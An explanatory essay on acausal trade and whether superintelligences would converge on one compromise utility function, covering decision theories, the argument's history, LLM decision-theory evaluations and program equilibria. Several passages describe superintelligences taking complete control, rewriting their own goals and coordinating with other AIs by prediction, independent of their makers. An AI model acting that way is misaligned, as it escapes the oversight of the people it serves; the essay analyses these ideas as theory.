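# Whether superintelligences would converge on one utility function through acausal trade, and whether human values could shape it

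## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some decision theorists argue that superintelligences, machine minds far more capable than any human, would bargain with one another even if no signal could ever pass between them, because each could work out what the others would do. They conclude that these minds would all end up acting on one compromise utility function, whatever goals they started with.

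The argument developed between 2008 and 2018, mostly on mailing lists, forums and blogs. It depends mainly on the disputed question of how to choose when somebody else reasons exactly as you do, and on the possibility that the universe is far larger than the part anyone can observe.

### Utility functions and a dilemma played against a copy

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it. The agent favors the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The definition doesn't limit what the numbers measure. The standard example in this literature is a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe, a simple goal that nobody shares.

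Two agents can each make the choice that is individually better for them and still both do worse than they could have. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Defecting then gives a player 1 more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector). But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have received if both had cooperated.

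If the second player is an exact copy of the first, in another room with the same information, the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each if both cooperate or 0 each if both defect. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives the original a reason to cooperate.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. A choice in one room has no effect in the other, so the agent can't change the probability q that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3q, so the agent defects.

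Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Here, cooperating is good news because it is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. If p is the probability that both players choose alike, the expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever p exceeds two thirds. For an exact copy p is 1, but with these payoffs an EDT agent would also cooperate with any player similar enough to make the same choice more than two thirds of the time.

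Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made any observation. Both rooms run the same policy. A policy of cooperating yields 2 and a policy of defecting yields 0, so the agent cooperates.

EDT and UDT agree about the copy but differ once an agent has learned something. The usual test is a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in his essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). God tosses a coin. On heads, he asks for $5. On tails, he pays out $1,000,000, but only to a person who, by his infallible prediction, would have handed over the $5 on heads. The coin lands heads. An EDT agent that has seen the coin keeps its money, because paying would now be evidence only of the loss. A UDT agent pays, because it judges the policy as it looked before the toss, when paying was worth half of $1,000,000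 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50. UDT agents will therefore give something up for the sake of a situation they already know they are not in, and some versions of the argument rely on this to extend the bargain from distant places to worlds that are merely possible.

Long before UDT had a name, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that agents who reason as you do will reach the same choice. Superrational players can follow the same rule and still act differently. In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty people who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars. If exactly one person asks, that person gets the money; otherwise nobody gets anything. A player who expects the other nineteen to settle on the same method will look for the one that works best when everyone uses it, which is to ask with a probability of one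 in twenty. Under that rule, exactly one player asks about 38 per cent of the time.

### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate or affect each other still both benefit, because each can predict what the other would do. Alexander explains it with a prisoner's dilemma between two people in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. If one runs her simulation and sees that the other plans to defect, she will defect too, and he can foresee this, so they seem to be heading for the worse result. But she can also think of an offer. The simulation of her in his room thinks of the same offer, so he knows about it, and she can check her simulation of him to see whether he accepts and sticks to the terms. If he does, both cooperate, and neither has to trust the other because each already knows what the other will do. Alexander also gives a simpler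 picture, in which both rooms contain copies of both brains, so the same negotiation takes place in each room and ends the same way.

Two agents that try to simulate each other perfectly risk an infinite regress of simulations inside simulations. The forum post *acausal normalcy* recommends that they instead write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which can avoid the regress and use far less computation.

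A trade must also benefit both parties. A comment on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a 2009 post by the cryptographer Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, gives a minimal example. Two possible worlds fork from a common past with equal probability. Agent A comes into being in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce either U1 units of what it values itself or U2 units of what the other values, where U2 is larger than U1. If each agent serves its own goal, the expected output for each goal, calculated from before the fork, is U1/2. If each serves the other's goal, it is U2/2. If U1 is 10 and U2 is 16, for example, the expected output for each goal rises from 5 to 8. As in ordinary commerce, the gain comes from each party making what it is better placed to make. In Alexander's example, a superintelligence that wants to protect all sentient beings turns one of its uninhabited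 stars into paperclips, and in exchange a paperclip maximiser in another universe spares a small, undeveloped civilisation.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) reaches a similar conclusion without predictions about particular partners. It means cooperating with similar reasoners in unreachable places because your cooperation is evidence of theirs. The idea was first called multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), and its main statement is Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The paper extends Hofstadter's reasoning from a single similar opponent to all the similar reasoners that a very large universe would contain. If people here take the values of those reasoners into account, that is evidence that the reasoners do the same for values held here, even though nothing travels between the two places. ECL doesn't require supercomputers, and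 Oesterheld meant it as practical advice for humans as well as an account of what smarter descendants might do.

An agent gains nothing by either route if its utility function covers only its own neighbourhood. For example, a machine that values only the paperclips in its own galaxy has no reason to trade with anyone outside it.

### Why there may be many civilisations out of reach

Light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach the Earth since the Big Bang, and because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves the most distant visible galaxies today will never get here. Cosmologists do not know how far space continues past that limit. If it continues far enough, under broadly similar conditions, then even a very improbable sequence of events, such as the rise of a technological civilisation, will occur many times. Oesterheld takes it as an insight of modern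 physics that humans live in a large universe or multiverse, but leaves open which kind.

Another candidate is the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches that in practice no longer affect each other. Alexander goes much further and adopts the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every logically coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe, with simpler ones existing "more", in some sense, than complicated ones. In this literature, "multiverse" means everything that exists, whatever its physical structure, including regions that can never affect one another.

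How a superintelligence would find its trading partners depends on the kind of reality it inhabits. In Tegmark's multiverse, it could start from first principles, modelling the simplest universes one after another to see what lives in them. In a single very large physical universe, it would have to generalise from the part it can see.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that AIs would pool their utility functions began with AIs that can interact directly. In *trade or merge?*, posted to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July 2008, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. The companies can trade, and bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which removes some of those costs but adds the permanent expense of making managers and staff serve the owners.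 Dai suggested that AIs would not have this problem if they merged. They could build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions, check once, during construction, that it will do so, and hand over everything they own. Any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one like this. AIs that cannot merge could instead modify themselves so that each maximises the same combined function, provided somebody can verify and enforce the agreement.

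Within two months Dai had found cases in which this fails, and they explain a caveat he attached to the later, larger claim. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, also of 2008, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same utility function, but for staples. They have a reason to deal because they cannot both succeed and could both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or taking half the universe each. Yet if they build an AI that maximises the sum of their two functions, it will pursue whichever goal has the better odds, even if the difference is tiny, and the other parent will get nothing. That parent would refuse to merge. Both would accept a successor that gave each of them close to a 50 per cent chance, for example by tossing a fair coin. But an expected utility maximiser can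 never rank a coin toss between two outcomes above both outcomes, so the successor that both parents would accept is not an expected utility maximiser.

Dai's other example is about AIs with different beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt requires giving up 2. Alone, each AI expects to get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2, so it tries. If they merged into an AI that averaged their beliefs, it would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either one, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and decline to merge.

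The next year, Wei Dai took the step from AIs in contact to agents everywhere in a post on indexical uncertainty (uncertainty about where or when one is in the world), which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 2009. In it, he argued against the independence axiom of standard decision theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery at the same odds between B and C. In other words, what happens in one possibility should not change what you want in another. In Dai's counterexample, a person and a clone wake in identical rooms, without knowing which of them is which, and have to choose between two vaccines by pressing a button. They want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works. The best choice in one room therefore depends on what happens in the other, and the right button is the one that gives the original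 the first vaccine and the clone the second.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied that the problem extended well beyond clones, since "possible worlds can trade with each other". People now quote the response to Nesov as the first statement of the argument. In it, the commenter asks whether all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, across all possible worlds, should conduct one global trade and "adopt a single set of preferences that represents a compromise" between their own. Two agents in the same world who know each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by each adopting a common set of preferences. The same logic applies to two agents in different possible worlds who have each identified the other. If every pair does this, or all agents do it in one global trade, everyone arrives at the same preferences. Writers on the subject usually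 credit the remark to Dai, and the wording supports them, because the commenter mentions "my original interest" in indexical uncertainty, the subject of the post above it. A parenthesis adds that the unified preferences need not take the form of expected utility maximisation, for the reason shown by the previous year's example of paperclips and staples.

Nesov's reply in the 2009 thread removed one apparent obstacle, which was that agents in different worlds cannot build a joint successor or hand over assets. He thought they did not need to, because merging is only a way of looking at a system. In his view, three cooperating agents can also be seen as two, one of which is a merger of two of the three, or as a single agent. If their actions fit together as a single mind would have arranged them, none of the agents has to change any further. Later versions of the argument therefore describe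 superintelligences as acting "as if" they had one utility function. Two months after the exchange, on 13 August, Dai posted the first account of what became UDT.

The same conclusion appeared on LessWrong twice more in 2012. One contributor, in a short post written after a discussion at a Seattle meetup, called it surprising and asked where the mistake was. The contributor assumed that the universe is big, with many chances for intelligent life, most of them too far apart ever to meet. The contributor also assumed that UDT, or its close relative timeless decision theory (TDT), is in some sense the obviously correct theory, so that many civilisations build it into their AIs. These AIs would begin with very different goals because their makers had different evolutionary histories. Each would study the universe, form a probability distribution over the goals of the others, and trade. Since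 each would expect a great many others, it would bargain away most of its influence over its own region, and its original goals would make only a minor difference to what it did there. Some who replied doubted that an AI could deduce the goals of strangers, and others doubted that the exchange was a good one.

The other appearance was a reader's question about a draft paper by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. Armstrong was defending the orthogonality thesis, formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds roughly that an agent of any level of intelligence can have any final goal. The reader asked whether acausal trade implied the opposite, a convergence theorem under which very powerful TDT agents would all settle on an average of their utility functions. The two claims are compatible, because the orthogonality thesis is about the goal an agent has and the trade argument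 is about the goal it acts on. The trade argument even depends on agents starting with different goals, since agents that all want the same thing have nothing to trade.

The phrase "values handshake" comes from fiction. Alexander's short story *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), first published about five years earlier, follows a newly built superintelligence that assumes an older and stronger one must already exist. It simulates that rival to negotiate a surrender, and learns that the rival was in the same position and had the same fear when it first woke. So they agree on terms that hold whichever of them turns out to be stronger. One option is for both to adopt the average of their two value systems. Each would then be nearly certain that its values will survive, instead of facing an even chance of annihilation, but would also have to serve the other's values.

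Alexander's 2018 essay gives the best-known version of the handshake. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would waste resources on weapons, might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and might drive the loser to a scorched-earth act such as destroying the universe. If both AIs can predict the result, fighting is also unnecessary. If, say, the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both could rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that aims for a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander prefers this to a treaty that divides the territory, because some materials may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a merged mind would use each for its best purpose without needing to trade.

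Weights of 0.6 on each paperclip and 0.4 on each thumbtack don't necessarily produce a 60-40 split. If the successor simply counted items, and a given lump of metal could become either one, it would make only paperclips, because each paperclip adds more utility. The same weights can produce a 60-40 split if each parent values additional items less the more it already has. With logarithmic utilities, for instance, the successor chooses the paperclip share x that maximises 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), which is x = 0.6. With plain counting, the parents would have to fix the split directly or agree on a lottery. Dai had met the same difficulty with staples.

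By then Oesterheld had given the idea its first long treatment, concluding that to get the full gains from trade, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all collaborators' utility functions. Alexander's essay arrives at the multiverse by a different argument. It supposes that life arises in each universe and eventually builds a superintelligence that takes complete control. These superintelligences model one another and could trade favours one at a time, but a values handshake is more efficient. Each therefore calculates which superintelligences are likely to exist elsewhere and how they would negotiate, then joins a pact whose members replace their own values with an average of everyone's. The essay argues that joining is always better than staying out, even on selfish grounds, so every sane superintelligence joins. Alexander then identifies the pact's objective with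 the moral law. He published the essay on 1 April, remarking that on April Fools' Day one can at least claim to be joking. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary that discusses the essay alongside the 2009 remark, treats it as serious and calls it plausible that many or most superintelligences would follow one dominant "universal law".

### The argument in seven premises

These statements overlap, and each leaves something unsaid. Put together, they require the following.

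1. There are many superintelligences out of contact with one another. They may be separated by distance, by time or by belonging to different universes. Their goals must differ, and there must be enough of them for the others' goals to weigh heavily against those of any single one.

2. They treat the choices of similar or predicting agents as depending on their own. EDT agents do so because their own choice is evidence about the others, and UDT agents because they are choosing a policy that others share or foresee. A CDT agent does not, and defects even against its own copy.

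3. They care what happens out of reach. A paperclip in a galaxy that an agent will never observe has to count for something in its utility function.

4. They can estimate each other's values. This does not require a portrait of each partner. A probability distribution over the goals of superintelligences in general would do, and the contributor of 2012 suggested how to get one: predict what kinds of planets exist, then how life might evolve on them, then what kinds of civilisation would follow.

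5. An efficient deal has all of them maximise one weighted sum of their utility functions, the compromise utility function. "Efficient" here means Pareto optimal: no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off.

6. They settle on the same weights. In the 2009 thread Dai already asked what rule would turn a list of agents, with their probabilities, preferences and resources, into one set of compromise preferences, and whether it had to be "uniquely fair or obvious" for everyone to agree without discussion. The agents also need a common scale. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten changes none of its own choices, but it multiplies that agent's pull on the sum by ten.

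7. None gains by staying out. Alexander asserts this for single superintelligences. Nesov required more, that the global arrangement be an improvement on whatever any smaller group could arrange among its own members.

The first four premises make a bargain possible, and the last three make it a single bargain with a single objective. Each premise can fail separately, with different results. If premise 2 holds for only some superintelligences, they could still converge among themselves while the rest pursue their original goals. If an agent cares about distant places with only part of its utility function, premise 3 brings only that part into the trade. For example, an agent might want happiness everywhere but beauty only at home. If premise 6 fails, each agent might maximise a different weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If premise 7 fails, there would be several blocs, each with its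 own compromise.

Even if all seven hold, superintelligences that share an objective could still behave very differently. Issawiki describes the universal law as a long list of conditional instructions, such as "if your universe has resources of a certain kind, take a certain action". Hofstadter's twenty players likewise shared one rule but acted differently. A paperclip maximiser that joined the pact would still run its own galaxy, but it would make whatever the shared utility function ranked highest for a galaxy of that kind, which might include very few paperclips.

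## Whether advanced agents would share a decision algorithm

The argument requires superintelligences to treat the choices of agents that resemble or predict them as depending on their own choices, but they needn't want the same things. Shared reasoning and shared values are easy to confuse because writers on the subject use "convergence" for several different claims. In Alexander's essay, the superintelligences reason alike, replace their values with an average and thereby arrive at the moral law, but each of these steps could happen without the others.

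### Four kinds of convergence

A paperclip maximiser that controls a galaxy might make some thumbtacks because it expects a thumbtack maximiser in some unreachable place to make paperclips in return. It would make no thumbtacks if it thought such a partner unlikely. The two machines would keep different goals but act as if they shared one. If they could meet, they wouldn't need a common decision procedure for this, since two agents using causal decision theory could arrange the same exchange with an enforceable contract.

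The machine may instead have rewritten its utility function to value thumbtacks for their own sake, in which case it would go on making them even if every other agent vanished. A CDT agent might make this change because a stronger neighbour demanded it, without thinking that thumbtacks mattered morally.

A third possibility is that the paperclip maximiser has come to believe that thumbtacks are good. If the thumbtack maximiser has independently come to believe that paperclips are good too, the two agree about what is right without having bargained. Their behaviour may not change, because a machine could accept that thumbtacks are good and still care only about paperclips.

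Finally, even if both machines run UDT, the paperclip maximiser might still make no thumbtacks. If each values only what happens in its own galaxy, neither can offer the other anything. A decision procedure determines how an agent acts given its goals and beliefs, so two agents can share one even if their goals and beliefs are entirely different.

According to the trade argument, agents would act as if they had one goal because of how they make decisions. They would not have to change their goals or agree on morality, although moral agreement among humans may separately help humans influence the outcome.

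### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

The orthogonality thesis may appear to refute all four claims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and holds that it can in principle accompany almost any final goal. The exceptions he allows include a very simple mind, which may be unable to hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

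The orthogonality thesis counts most directly against the idea that intelligence alone would lead agents to the same morality. Bostrom argues that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a superintelligence might not act on them. It could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or it could have another desire strong enough to override them. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones get built, so it would still be true if every existing superintelligence happened to have the same goal.

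Agents could also change their goals deliberately. They usually have a reason not to, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Bostrom lists several exceptions, one of which resembles a merger. An agent may lose good deals because potential partners don't trust it, so it adopts keeping its word as a final goal and lets them verify the change. Agents that could alter their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

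The thesis implies nothing about decision procedures. A CDT agent and an EDT agent, each playing against a copy of itself, can agree on every fact, including that the copy will make the same choice. They disagree about whether that fact is a reason to cooperate, and being better at prediction wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Why capable agents might come to trade acausally

One argument for convergence is that CDT agents do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a CDT agent playing its copy gets 0, while EDT and UDT agents playing theirs get 2. A defender of CDT can reply that the CDT agent never had the chance to get 2, since its copy was going to defect anyway. But a paperclip maximiser that expects to play many such games and can edit its own code still has a reason to become an agent that gets 2, because it values CDT only as a means to paperclips.

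Uncertainty about decision theory might also lead an agent to act on evidential decision theory (EDT), even if it gave EDT only a modest probability, provided its makers built it to weigh rival theories. If causal decision theory (CDT) is right, an agent that helps distant strangers gives up a little of its own output, but if EDT is right, the same choice is evidence about what a vast number of similar agents do, so far more is at stake.

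Playing against a copy of oneself may also be more ordinary for machines than for people. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that separate AI agents may use the same module to make decisions. A game against an exact copy is a thought experiment for humans, but a developer that runs many copies of one program routinely creates such games and has a practical reason to care how the copies play them.

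### Son of CDT

The argument from self-modification supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a partner will scan it on Tuesday and play a game with it on Wednesday. The partner predicts the agent's move perfectly and cooperates only if it predicts cooperation. If the agent leaves itself unchanged, the partner will predict defection and both will get 0. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday to cooperate in this game, the partner will predict cooperation and both will get 2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes a better outcome.

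Now suppose the scan happened on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can change the prediction, and becoming a cooperator would lower its payoff by 1 whatever the partner predicted. So under CDT, the agent should keep defecting in that game.

Decision theorists call the resulting agent "son of CDT". It cooperates with predictors who rely on what it has become since the change, and defects against those who rely on anything earlier. It may understand UDT perfectly and know that a UDT agent would have got 2 in the game with the Sunday scan. But converting on Thursday could not change Sunday's scan any more than converting on Monday could, so it never has a reason to become a UDT agent. Two CDT agents that rewrote themselves in different years would have different cut-off dates.

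EDT agents also have a reason to change their decision algorithm, but they end up with a different one. Before the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent prefers to be an agent that pays, so it can rewrite itself to pay for all future tosses, though not for a coin it has already seen land. Its connection with similar agents in distant galaxies survives the rewrite because that connection never relied on causation. If it changes in a way that preserves their cooperation, that is evidence that they do too. A UDT agent already judges policies from before any observation, so it pays even for a coin it has already seen land. Agents that start from these three theories could therefore keep different algorithms for ever, even if they are highly intelligent and free to redesign themselves.

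CDT agents might cooperate with partners who simulate them in detail. Suppose the partner runs one perfect simulation of the agent and copies whatever move the simulation makes. The agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and gives each a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, cooperating causes the partner to cooperate, which raises the original's payoff by 3. If it is the original, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. The expected gain is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, so a CDT agent that cares about the original's payoff cooperates. This works only if the partner runs a simulation that the agent might be, so it doesn't work with partners who reason from proofs or statistics.

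### Who is left to trade with

A superintelligence beyond the cosmic horizon might predict what kinds of machines arise on planets like Earth by reasoning from physics and evolution. No change a machine makes here will ever affect that superintelligence, so apart from the exception just described, son of CDT has no reason to cooperate with it, however good its predictions are. Son of CDT could still cooperate with copies made after its self-modification, or with agents that later receive its signals and inspect its code. But acausal trade is between parties with no such connection, so son of CDT would use almost all of a galaxy it controlled for its own goals.

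This changes the conclusion but does not overturn it. If one superintelligence in a thousand were willing to trade acausally, a large enough universe would still contain an enormous number of traders, but if all superintelligences held equal territory, those traders would control only a thousandth of the total. The traders also might not form a single group, since UDT agents could want to include merely possible worlds that the successors of EDT agents would ignore.

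Even if two agents both follow EDT, they could have such different beliefs, or approximate the theory so differently, that one's choice is poor evidence about the other's. Kundu and colleagues offer a way to treat this as a matter of degree. All players start with the same strategy, and b is the probability that another player switches with you if you switch. The strategy is stable if no player gains by switching, given b. When b is 0, this is the usual Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the only stable strategy is the one that is best when everyone uses it.

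In the prisoner's dilemma used here, switching from defection to cooperation lowers your payoff by 1 for certain and raises it by 3 with probability b. Cooperation is therefore better when b is greater than one third. This matches the previous section's threshold for an EDT agent, a two-thirds chance that both players choose alike. At that level, the other player cooperates with probability 2/3 if you cooperate and 1/3 if you defect, a difference of one third.

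Kundu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for groups. If n players all have the same b, a stable strategy falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs. With b at 0.99, this is 1 per cent for two players and 63 per cent for 101. These figures are upper limits, and the actual loss could be much smaller. They apply only to symmetric games, in which the players have interchangeable roles, whereas superintelligences would have different goals and resources. Still, when agents reason almost identically, the guarantee is much weaker for a huge pact than for two agents.

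### When competing AGIs rewrite their goals

Even CDT agents could reach a common utility function by another route. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines able to do the full range of intellectual work, would change their own goals to get better treatment from others. With enough competition, they might all end up with nearly the same goals.

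In the simplest case, an AGI promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AGI gains nothing by rewarding her. She foresees this, so she isn't nice. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly lower its utility, she can believe the promise, and the AGI ends up better off by its original utility function. Miller and colleagues set three conditions for such a change: the AGI must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and the others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

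Their argument for convergence also assumes a struggle for survival, in which many AGIs compete for resources they need to stay alive and a slight disadvantage is fatal. All the AGIs have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Every day, each AGI plays a game that includes a prisoner's dilemma with another AGI chosen at random. AGIs can reliably agree to cooperate only by displaying that intention in their utility functions. Let p be the share of its utility function that an AGI devotes to influencing others in this way. If a higher p brings in more resources and many AGIs are close to starving, competition drives p towards 1. And if one utility function is better than all others at acquiring resources, AGIs without it die out.

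Miller and colleagues point out ways this could fail. The best utility function might be different near a black hole than in the space between galaxies, or aggressive and passive AGIs might settle into a stable mixture. If the AGIs managed to coordinate, they could agree on a maximum for p and keep most of their original goals. The argument also challenges only the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can accompany almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak version requires only that some environment allows each combination.

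None of this applies to agents that can never meet. A superintelligence beyond the horizon can only predict what a paperclip maximiser will do. It can't inspect the maximiser's code, refuse to ally with it or take its resources. If it correctly predicts that the maximiser will make thumbtacks, it has no reason to care whether the maximiser values them or is keeping its side of a trade. Rewriting its own values would be pointless for a CDT maximiser, since no distant agent could respond to the change, and unnecessary for an EDT or UDT maximiser, which could make the thumbtacks anyway.

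Acausal trade is supposed to lead to a weighted sum of everyone's original goals, while competition favors goals that help a machine win allies and resources. If many regions went through this kind of competition, the survivors would have similar goals, and so less to offer one another in an acausal trade.

An example from Miller and colleagues shows why an agent might prefer to trade without rewriting its goals. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. A more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they accept. The original paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes and now opposes paperclips. If it had only acted as if it shared the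 alliance's goal, it would have judged the second offer by the number of paperclips and refused.

### What language models favour

Researchers have begun to measure which decision theories language models favor. In 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about what others do or have predicted. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, and CDT recommends taking both.

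The dataset is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of its 537 multiple-choice questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. A model can therefore show that it understands CDT without endorsing it.

More capable models tend to give answers closer to EDT. Kundu and colleagues credit this finding to Oesterheld and his co-authors, and note that the AI company Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But the researcher Emery Cooper reviewed the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and found that 16 were misleading as measures of its views. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will make an agent behave more like CDT. The model answers no,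 which counts as the CDT answer, but one can answer no without favouring CDT. On 13 of 17 other questions, EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, all recommend the same answer, so a preference for one of the other two can't explain the model's departures from EDT on those questions.

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, usually completing the switch by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100. GPT-4o mixed the two moves throughout. Each result comes from only ten samples, but the differences between models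 are large.

The cooperating models' written reasoning often resembled Hofstadter's superrationality, the kind of reasoning the trade argument depends on, and it mentioned their own payoff much more than the common good. But the Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a reaction to the word "similar" in a prompt.

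Training can also push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded responses more likely. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. If 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, for example, each cooperating answer gets about 0.47 and each defecting one gets 1.6, while the average across all 16 is 0.75. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the answers would get higher grades if all 16 cooperated than if all 16 defected.

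After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters chose an artificial setting to make the effect easy to find. They think it very unlikely that companies will train commercial models on games like these, and say that deliberate training might easily reverse the effect. But the result counts against reading the trend towards EDT as a sign that intelligence by itself leads to EDT, because a modest amount of training, with no argument for CDT in it, changed the model's opinion on an abstract question.

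Human writing may explain much of the apparent agreement between models. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post about an informal test, reports that all the major models it covers take one box. One possible reason it gives is that people who write about decision theory online tend to favour that answer. Because the models learned from overlapping text, their answers are not independent evidence, and a superintelligence built by another species would have learned from none of that text. The tests also cover only what a model would do in a puzzle, whereas the son of CDT argument depends on what an agent would choose to become once it could rewrite itself.

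## Predicting agents one can never observe

A paperclip maximiser that wants to trade with a distant thumbtack maximiser has to predict a partner that is also predicting it. If each tries to simulate the other completely, the result is an infinite regress of simulations inside simulations.

Game theorists and logicians have found several ways to avoid this regress, but these assume that each agent has the other's source code. Agents that cannot reach each other would have to guess that code. Uncertainty about who else exists is a bigger obstacle than the regress.

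### Simulations that end

One way to study mutual prediction is to have players submit programs instead of moves. Each program reads the others' source code and outputs a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that such programs can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. The players must be able to reach the outcome by choosing their moves independently, and each must get at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

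In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies get 2 each, and a player who submits anything else against it can get no more than 0. The arrangement is fragile because two versions that differ only in the name of one variable will defect against each other, and civilisations that have never met are very unlikely to write exactly the same code.

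A sturdier program would run its opponent and copy the opponent's move, so that only behaviour mattered, but two such programs would run each other for ever. In 2019 Oesterheld solved this problem with a program that cooperates at once with a small probability ε, say 0.05, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the program that ran it copies the move, and so on up to the real players. An opponent that always defects gets 3 only 5 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.15, whereas it would get 2 by cooperating.

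This method fails when three players each simulate the other two, because every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, which makes more than 600 in the tenth generation alone. Picking one opponent at random to simulate doesn't always help, because a player who sees that opponent defect can't tell whether it is cheating or punishing a third player for cheating in a deeper simulation.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and uses the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position zero, it moves immediately. At any later position, it simulates all the programs at every earlier position, by giving them the sequence with some of its first entries removed, and then responds to the history of play. The process must end because every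 simulation has a lower position than the program that runs it. A program cannot determine whether it is the real player or a simulation.

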